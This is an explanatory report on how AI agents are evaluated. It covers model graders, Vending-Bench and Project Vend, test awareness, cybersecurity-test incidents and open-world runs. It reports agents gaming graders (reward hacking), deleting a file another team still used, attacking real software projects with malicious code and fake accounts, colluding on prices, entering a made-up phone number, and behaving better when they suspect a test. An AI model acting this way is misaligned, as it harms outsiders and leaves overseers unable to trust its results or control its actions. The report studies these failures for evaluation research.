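GDPval-AA, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses GDPval's published tasks but has an AI model grade the work. The AI grader compares two models' submissions at a time, and Artificial Analysis converts the wins and losses into a rating for each model, much as Chatbot Arena does with votes.

In OpenAI's version, winning or tying half the comparisons means that other professionals judged the model's work about as good as an experienced professional's. A GDPval-AA rating instead shows how often a third model rates one model's work above another's. The ratings would be the same whether all of the models were good enough to replace the professional or none were. But grading with a model lets Artificial Analysis test new models soon after their release, whereas grading with human experts would be slow and expensive.

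OpenAI built an AI judge for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Under the simple model above, these rates imply that the judge picks the better work about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. The five-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to a gap of about seven points in accuracy.

The judge's mistakes may also follow a pattern, and researchers have found several:

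- A judge may favour whichever answer it reads first, or whichever it reads last. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this, at twice the cost.
- It may prefer longer or more polished work, even when the extra length adds nothing.
- It may prefer work by its own model family. A judge from another company helps, or a panel of several judges, but only if they don't share the same tastes.

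More comparisons make the rating more precise, but they don't reduce the bias from errors like these. People have biases too, including some of the same ones, but those biases vary across a panel of experts. A single model judge has the same biases on every task, so a developer who learns them can raise its model's rating without improving the work.

For this reason, a tester has to check a judge against experts on the kind of work it will grade, and check it again when the models improve. A judge that can tell a bad financial report from a decent one may not be able to pick the better of two good ones. METR suspects that GDPval-AA scores can mislead people about a model's usefulness in the same way that SWE-bench scores can.

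### Agents that exploit the grader

Agents sometimes look for a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers train many models by rewarding them for high scores, so a model may learn to prioritize the score over doing the task.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

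*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a wider range of cheating rates, from 4.1% of runs for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The margins of error are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the models that cheated least is uncertain, but it clearly cheated far less than the models with the highest rates.

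In these rates, Gray Swan counts both agents that fool a grader and agents that cross a boundary they should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The company keeps its scenarios private, so outsiders can't judge how many such cases they would call cheating. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

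Cheating can inflate scores much more in some settings than in others. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A reader who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated their ability by more than half. Explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got some passes by cheating, and for four the instructions backfired.

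Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. The rate depends on the tasks, the models and the definition of cheating, so a figure from one benchmark can't be used to correct scores on another.

Agents' beliefs about the grader also affect whether they cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. When agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Labelling the cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. If a team of agents shares its work during a test, many more cheats may therefore follow even if the grader catches the first one.

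Testers usually use another model judge to look for cheating, and that judge can also make mistakes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) checked its monitor against cases that people had identified by hand and revised it to reduce false alarms. The institute still treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cheating.

### Consistent grading and training to the test

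Clear criteria make grading consistent, but a developer can also train a model on them. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for training models. The scores given to an agent's work can also be used to reward the agent during training.

Cognition is a useful test case because it makes both models and a benchmark, FrontierCode. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-1.7* that Cognition develops its principles of good software engineering in FrontierCode and now in training as well. Although this isn't the same as training on FrontierCode's tasks, it could still raise scores on FrontierCode more than on other benchmarks, as practice on similar tasks does.

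Cognition's SWE-2.1, like SWE-2 before it, started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the training had mainly taught it FrontierCode's criteria, its gains should be concentrated there:

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Gain | SWE-2.1's lead over Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 21.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 25.8 | −9.7 |
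| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 71.0 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5 | 54.9 | 22.4 | 16.1 |

The gains point to broad improvement, since SWE-2.1 improved more on three of the other benchmarks than on FrontierCode. The last column gives more reason for suspicion, because SWE-2.1 scores twice as high as Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode, which SWE-2.1's maker, Cognition, designed, but scores lower on Terminal-Bench. SWE-2.1 may have learned FrontierCode's particular standards, or Cognition may care more than Moonshot about code that a maintainer would accept, which is what FrontierCode is supposed to measure.

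SWE-2 fell from third of eight models on FrontierCode 1.1 to sixth on 2.0, as expected if it had been fitted too closely to the old criteria. But its score dropped by 26.1 points and Kimi K3's dropped by 26.5, so harder tasks alone could explain a drop of that size.

So the evidence that precise criteria invite narrow training is only suggestive in this case. Vague criteria wouldn't prevent such training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote without a rubric, yet Singh and colleagues more than doubled a model's win rate on a similar test by training it on Arena data. To train this way, developers need a grader they can consult many thousands of times or a large record of its verdicts, but the grader doesn't have to follow written rules.

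When an expert needs an hour for each comparison, it is hard to train a model against her judgments, mainly because of the time and expense. A model judge that imitates her well enough to replace her in the evaluation could also replace her in training, and a model could then learn to raise its scores without doing better work. Testers can guard against this by still having experts compare a sample of each new model's work. If the judge's scores keep rising but the experts don't increasingly prefer the newer work, the model has probably learned to do what the judge rewards rather than what experts value.

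## How real should a test environment be?

Even a perfect grader can only judge what an agent does during the test. The agent may face problems in real use that the test didn't include, or it may behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has had AI agents run both a simulated business called Vending-Bench and a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

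### A simulated shop and a real one

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent looks up products on the web, orders them from suppliers by email, sets prices and directs a second agent that fills the machine and collects the cash. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about them. A formula decides what the customers buy. In simplified form:

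Daily sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × price difference) × adjustments

The price difference is how far the agent's price is above or below normal, and the elasticity measures how strongly buyers react to it. If a drink normally sells 10 cans a day and has an elasticity of −1.5, a price 20% above normal cuts sales by 30% (1.5 × 20%), to seven cans. The adjustments include the weather, the day of the week and the range of products.

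In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a real shop. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could send Claudius messages. Some parts were still staged. Claudius couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
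| Length | 5 to 10 hours per run | About a month |
| Repeats | Five runs per model | One |
| Main costs | About 25 million tokens per run | Stock, and people to restock and supervise |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees |
| Result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218; its worst run ended at $476 | The shop lost money |

Five simulated runs would cost about $375 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input price of $3 per million tokens. The real shop needed people to do physical work, for which Andon Labs charged it by the hour, and to monitor the agents. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), staff could still check almost every customer conversation by hand, but they needed AI monitors for the rest of the agents' output.

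Vending-Bench ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, and the model made money in only three of the runs. The other two ended at or just below the starting $500, so the three good runs must have averaged about $3,370. If the same agent had run a real shop once, the result could have looked like a success or a failure. The one person who tried the simulation finished with $844, less than Sonnet's average but more than any model had after its worst run.

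The real shop revealed failures that the simulation couldn't produce, because the simulation calculated sales with a formula and had no customers who could haggle. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. After one of them asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. Someone pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

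Other failures appeared in both settings. In its shortest simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock products that hadn't arrived yet, declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. In the real shop, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security staff. The simulation was therefore useful for predicting that agents could lose track of the facts during long jobs, but not for predicting the discounts.

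A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the business improved with newer models and better tools, and largely stopped having weeks with a loss. Customers still found new weaknesses. Claudius and an AI "chief executive" were ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

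The cause of the improvement is unclear because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools during the same period, and its employees were getting tired of pressing for discounts. In a simulation, a tester could change only the model and keep the customers as demanding as before.

Andon Labs has since made its simulation messier, based on what happened with real machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in an August 2026 contest between three models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a machine with rivals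 nearby will earn less than one without.

It seems sensible to use both real and simulated environments. A real shop can expose a failure that nobody thought to simulate, and researchers can then use a simulation to test many models for it cheaply.

### Models that notice the test

While competing in the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, according to a Sky News report carried by Radio Royal. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five such contests, and that it described the plan in its reasoning as "technically collusion". A model may break rules in a simulation that it would follow in a real business, so it is unclear how much these results reveal about what the models would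 do in one.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. A model that notices a test can behave well until it ends, much as a driver slows down near a police car, but it can't as easily fake an ability it lacks. Awareness can still distort tests of ability, because a model could deliberately do badly, or recognise a published test and look for leaked answers like those that agents found for BrowseComp. UK AISI calls testing what models will actually do "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do.

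Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, the measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2%, or 18.2%. If a later version suspects a test in 80% of runs, the measured rate falls to 5.6%. The later version looks much safer, but it behaves the same in real use.

Awareness can also make a model misbehave more than it would in real use, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may decide that nothing it does can hurt anyone. So testers need to know whether the model thinks it is only in a game or thinks someone is checking its conduct. Many models seem to think both at different points in a run.

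The simplest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model mentions a test without prompting. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when testers were evaluating it. In tests from the same period of whether models would sabotage safety research, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 suggested less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested. When asked directly, though, both models could distinguish tests from real use, so a model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it.

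### Telling a model that its target is real

A stronger method is to change what the model knows and see whether its behaviour changes. The UK's AI Security Institute did this after a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project unrelated to the task. The model submitted malicious code and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. At first the institute wasn't sure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

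On long tasks, a scaffold periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary so that it fits in the model's context window. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary from just before the attack and let the model continue from there. Software with no internet access simulated the responses to the model's commands, so the replays couldn't harm anyone. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would hurt anyone.

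After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%.

If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely believed the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have lowered the attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, the model inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument they found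 was for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

The replays have their own weakness, which is that they really were simulations, and a model that noticed would have had some reason to ignore the edits. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often. They think the problem was small for Mythos 5, but they had to judge this from the model's reasoning and answers, which may not reveal everything that influenced it.

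### Better behaviour or better detection?

The same researchers then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The results of the models' commands were fabricated, and the researchers also checked how often each model stated this in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Said results were fabricated |
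|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Astra's 32% attack rate is hard to interpret because Astra usually knew that its actions had no effect, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. A low rate can also mislead. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning suggests that practical obstacles usually stopped it. Claude Opus 5 mostly held back because it judged an attack harmful or out of bounds. With easier targets, GPT-5.5 might have attacked more.

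Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of its runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it correctly identified a test of conduct 45% of the time, and the newer models did so more often. The improvement could come from better training or from better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute. The institute itself says it can't confidently credit the training.

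Evaluators can look only at runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but this may leave them with too little data. Suppose a model never attacks in 100 runs. Its true attack rate is then probably below 3%. If it mentioned a test in 80 of those runs, only the other 20 provide much evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and its true attack rate then could be as high as 14%. Even in some of those 20, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

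Testers can also try to give the model fewer reasons to suspect a test. In a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026), Andon Labs advised making the setting realistic and creating incentives to misbehave without forcing the model to do so. A contrived dilemma with only one tempting way out is easy to recognise as a test. Realism helps, but it can also allow the agent to affect real people.

### When a test reaches real systems

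Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, an agent usually tries to break into a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers often turn off the safeguards that would block hacking in a released model, to find out the most an agent can do. Without those safeguards, isolating the test from real systems is especially important.

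On 21 July, OpenAI made the first disclosure, about an attack on Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models. METR later found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated with one another. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, left Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet, TechSpot reported. Anthropic had believed the environments were cut off, and had told the models so. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

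The first search missed some records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found no further cases as serious as the four. So the testers had been wrong about the boundary and, for months, had not noticed that agents were crossing it.

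UK AISI's mistake was different, because it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose to make conditions realistic. It had assumed that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) didn't need an explicit warning against deceiving outsiders. Cyber Daily reports that the tasks had also been set up wrongly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, ten of which included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of detecting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5.

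About one run in five is far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006. The two rates can't be compared directly, since most of Anthropic's runs probably involved neither an impossible task nor an obvious way out. But the contrast suggests that small changes to a test's set-up can greatly change the results, and that a model's good record under one set-up doesn't reliably predict its record under another.

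Anthropic then gave METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. UK AISI stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. It also added real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and searched about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets the new standard that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

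Safer tests can be less convincing to the model. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI tested it in an entirely simulated setting so that it couldn't touch a real system, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The model went on to call its results fabricated in 89% of runs. The incidents also make it harder to justify discounting bad behaviour when a model says its surroundings are fake, because Mythos 5 said the same thing about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

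A test environment can be partly real and partly simulated. In Project Vend, the customers were real because they were the interesting part, but Claudius couldn't pay for anything without a human's approval. Most of its mistakes cost Anthropic a little money and amused the staff. Limits like these suit a shop better than a cybersecurity test, where the dangerous action is often what testers need to study.

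### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can also make tests more realistic by reusing conversations that people have already had with their models. In late 2025, OpenAI described a method it calls production evaluations. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the model's last reply and has a new model write its own. An automatic grader then checks the new reply for misconduct, such as deceiving the user. Because a real person wrote the request, it has few signs of an invented scenario, and OpenAI found that models were much less likely to mention being tested than in conventional evaluations.

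The method can also find problems that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI used it to study a behavior of GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched for information. Few testers would think to write a scenario for this behavior, which arose because a flaw in training had rewarded the model for using the browser whether or not it was useful.

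Generating new replies to a random sample of real conversations is cheap, because nobody has to invent scenarios or build an environment. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 4,000 tokens per conversation and $5 per million tokens, the new replies would cost about $600, plus grading. Situations also appear in the sample about as often as they do in real use, so the developer can estimate how many users a fault would affect. Invented scenarios don't allow this estimate, because the testers decide how often each situation appears.

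When a test reuses old conversations, an earlier model wrote the previous replies, and the new model might have taken the conversation somewhere else. People may also use a more capable model for work that they never gave the old one. Agents are even harder to test this way. If the original agent sent an email or changed a file, the tester can't repeat the action on the user's account and has to simulate the result, which brings back the clues that the model is being tested. Real conversations were supposed to avoid those clues.

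The bigger obstacle for everyone else is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their employers and their marriages, and deleting names doesn't always hide who they are. OpenAI can publish how often a fault occurs but not the conversations behind that figure, so outsiders have to trust the company's grading and can't run the same test on a rival's model.

With a secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, an outside evaluator might be able to run its grading program on the developer's data and receive only the totals. The evaluator would still need some assurance that the developer had supplied a fair sample of conversations, including embarrassing ones. Researchers can also use collections of chats that people have agreed to make public. Anyone can repeat a test on those, but the volunteers may not be typical users, and developers can train on the chats.

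## What can a single long run in the real world show?

Project Vend followed one agent in one shop, and nobody can rerun it with the same customers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open-world evaluations like this are still worth doing, because benchmarks are bad at finding the most an agent can do under favourable conditions. Knowing this upper bound gives the people affected more time to prepare, because something that now takes $1,000, a patient tester and a little help may soon be cheap and common.

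A tester running only one task can give it more money and help than a benchmark can give to each of several hundred. The tester can also rehearse the task and fix faults in the set-up before the real run. Repairing a benchmark can take months, and the older models then need retesting. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that convincing sandboxes are getting harder to build, so the real environment can be cheaper as well as more valid.

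### What one success implies

A single success settles whether something is possible. If an agent has published an app, then agents can publish apps, and later failures won't change that. But one success gives very little idea of how often the agent would succeed:

| Result | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 success in 10 runs | 0.3% to 45% |
| 9 successes in 10 runs | 55% to 99.7% |
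| 0 successes in 2 runs | 0% to 84% |

These are 95% intervals. After one success in one run, the agent might succeed anywhere from once in 40 attempts to every time. One success in ten runs rules out a reliable agent.

A low success rate may still be enough for someone who can afford to keep trying. At $1,000 an attempt, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would cost an average of $10,000 per success. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting successes per dollar, or pass@k over many runs, where testers can afford it.

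The intervals are also valid only if the tester reports every run. An agent with a 7% chance of success has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. If the tester publishes only a successful run, readers will think the agent succeeded in its only run.

### An app on the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The experiment had all five features they use to classify such evaluations. It took place on a live platform, lasted days, consisted of one task, allowed human help, and relied on close reading of the logs.

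The researchers were more interested in the other steps of publishing an app than in the programming. The agent had to set up signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's compliance forms and deal with any objections from Apple's reviewers.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can use a browser and keep working for days. It had a virtual Mac with broad permissions, and accounts for email, GitHub and Apple's developer service. The researchers told the agent that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They thought a capable model would probably realize it was being tested anyway, and that knowing this mattered less in a test of ability than in a test of conduct.

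Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees. Two dry runs then exposed problems with the scaffold. Both stopped before submission to avoid adding to Apple's review queue.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, as the Kapoor and colleagues essay on the experiment explains:

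| What a person did | Why | Counted against the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a two-factor login | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | No |
| Logged in to the developer account | Apple's requirements | No |
| Restarted OpenClaw | The scaffold had crashed | No |
| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy | No |
| Reminded the agent about its login details | It couldn't find details it had already received | Yes |

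After the reminder, the agent found a stored access key and went back to checking on the app without logging in, so the researchers treated this as a failure of memory rather than an inability to use the account. They also acknowledge that excusing the OpenClaw crash was a judgement call. Excusing it makes sense if the question is what the model can do, but a company that wanted to leave the whole system unattended would have to count the crash as a failure.

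The agent made another mistake that nobody noticed until a later review of the logs. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent entered a number reserved for fiction instead of asking for a real one. It may have done so because it knew the researchers were counting its requests for help.

The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking Apple's review queue, because the researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes. Partway through the wait, the agent began handing the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes without being asked. This cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

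A pass-or-fail score would have left out most of this. In an automatic test with nobody available to approve the login, the agent would probably have failed for a reason unrelated to its ability. If the testers had removed that obstacle, it would have passed, and the score would not have shown the invented phone number, the lost login details or the cheaper way of checking the queue. It also would not have shown that the app's sound switch does nothing and that its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers approved the app anyway, so even acceptance by a real institution is only a rough guide to quality.

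The result is most useful as a warning about spam. A spammer would have to set up the system only once. If each further app cost $25 to build and submit, and Apple accepted only one in ten, each published app would cost about $250, plus the cost of checking the queue. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them. Apple raised no objections when it reviewed this app, so the experiment gives no evidence of how an agent would respond to a rejection.

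### The dispute over the C compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it also passed 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, an established C compiler.

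The compiler also had serious weaknesses. The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once its own code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. The first complaint on the project's public page was that it couldn't compile "hello world", traditionally a beginner's first program.

Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics compared the compiler with what a competent specialist would have produced. Kapoor and colleagues think both reactions were possible because no one had specified what the project was measuring. The project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for other people to use.

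Accounts of the project also differ on how independent the agents were. Carlini writes that such teams work "without active human intervention". Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes "minimal supervision", and InfoQ titled its article *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). These descriptions are compatible because much of the human work came before the run. Carlini designed the tests, the working environment and the feedback that let the agents continue without him. Someone who knew less about testing compilers might have spent the same $20,000 and got a much worse result.

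The project also gives some idea of when the ability appeared. According to Carlini's post, earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites. A few runs are enough to show a change that big, but not to distinguish two models of similar ability.

### Two unpublished research questions

CRUX then turned to AI research, where success is harder to recognise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluation. An agent gets the main question from a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

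Other projects have submitted AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them, but conference reviewing is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the leading AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

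Kirgis and colleagues used two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first was whether changing a language model's weights could control separate traits of its personality. The second was how to build an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work without access to the right answers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments.

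The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers even found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early attempts. The trouble began when those ideas ran into difficulty:

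- The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five.
- The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small or artificial tests. It then spent its remaining time on a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work.
- Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new idea.
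- Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The logs show that the low scores weren't caused by agents running out of money. The researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions.

The scaffold could also have caused the failures. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the alarm run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. But the two papers failed in similar ways despite the different number of restarts. To check further, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It tested its ideas on real data, which the Claude agents had mostly not done, but it also ran experiments that were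 too small and contributed nothing new.

Two rejections are compatible with a success rate as high as 84%, so the recurring pattern of failure is better evidence than the count. A success would have shown that agents can do such research, but the failures don't set an upper bound on their ability. Anthropic had limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the company's strongest model. They plan to repeat the experiment with more papers, newer models and better scaffolds.

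The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Several members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. As a partial check, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this was too pessimistic.

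### Objections and reporting rules

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for anyone who runs an open-world evaluation:

- State what ability the evaluation is meant to measure.
- Record every human intervention and the reason for it.
- Analyse the logs and publish them.
- Monitor the agent during the run.
- Do dry runs first.
- Report the cost.

The recommendations answer some objections to these studies much better than others. They can't do much about the objection that open-world evaluations don't rank models. Suppose one agent succeeds 50% of the time and another 20% of the time. If each gets one run, there is a 40% chance that only the better agent succeeds, a 10% chance that only the worse one does, and a 50% chance that they tie. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and say that the purpose is to find out what an agent can do. Stating that purpose clearly at least discourages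 readers from ranking agents on a single success.

Selective reporting is a more serious problem. Often the only account of an open-world evaluation comes from the people who ran it, and sometimes they also sell the model. Published logs let outsiders check the run that the testers chose to report, but not whether there were others. Dry runs make the number of attempts even less clear, because the "single" run may be the third attempt with an improved scaffold. CRUX discloses its dry runs and has published failures as well as a success, but none of the six recommendations explicitly requires a list of every attempt. Testers could address this by announcing each experiment before it starts and reporting the result whatever it is.

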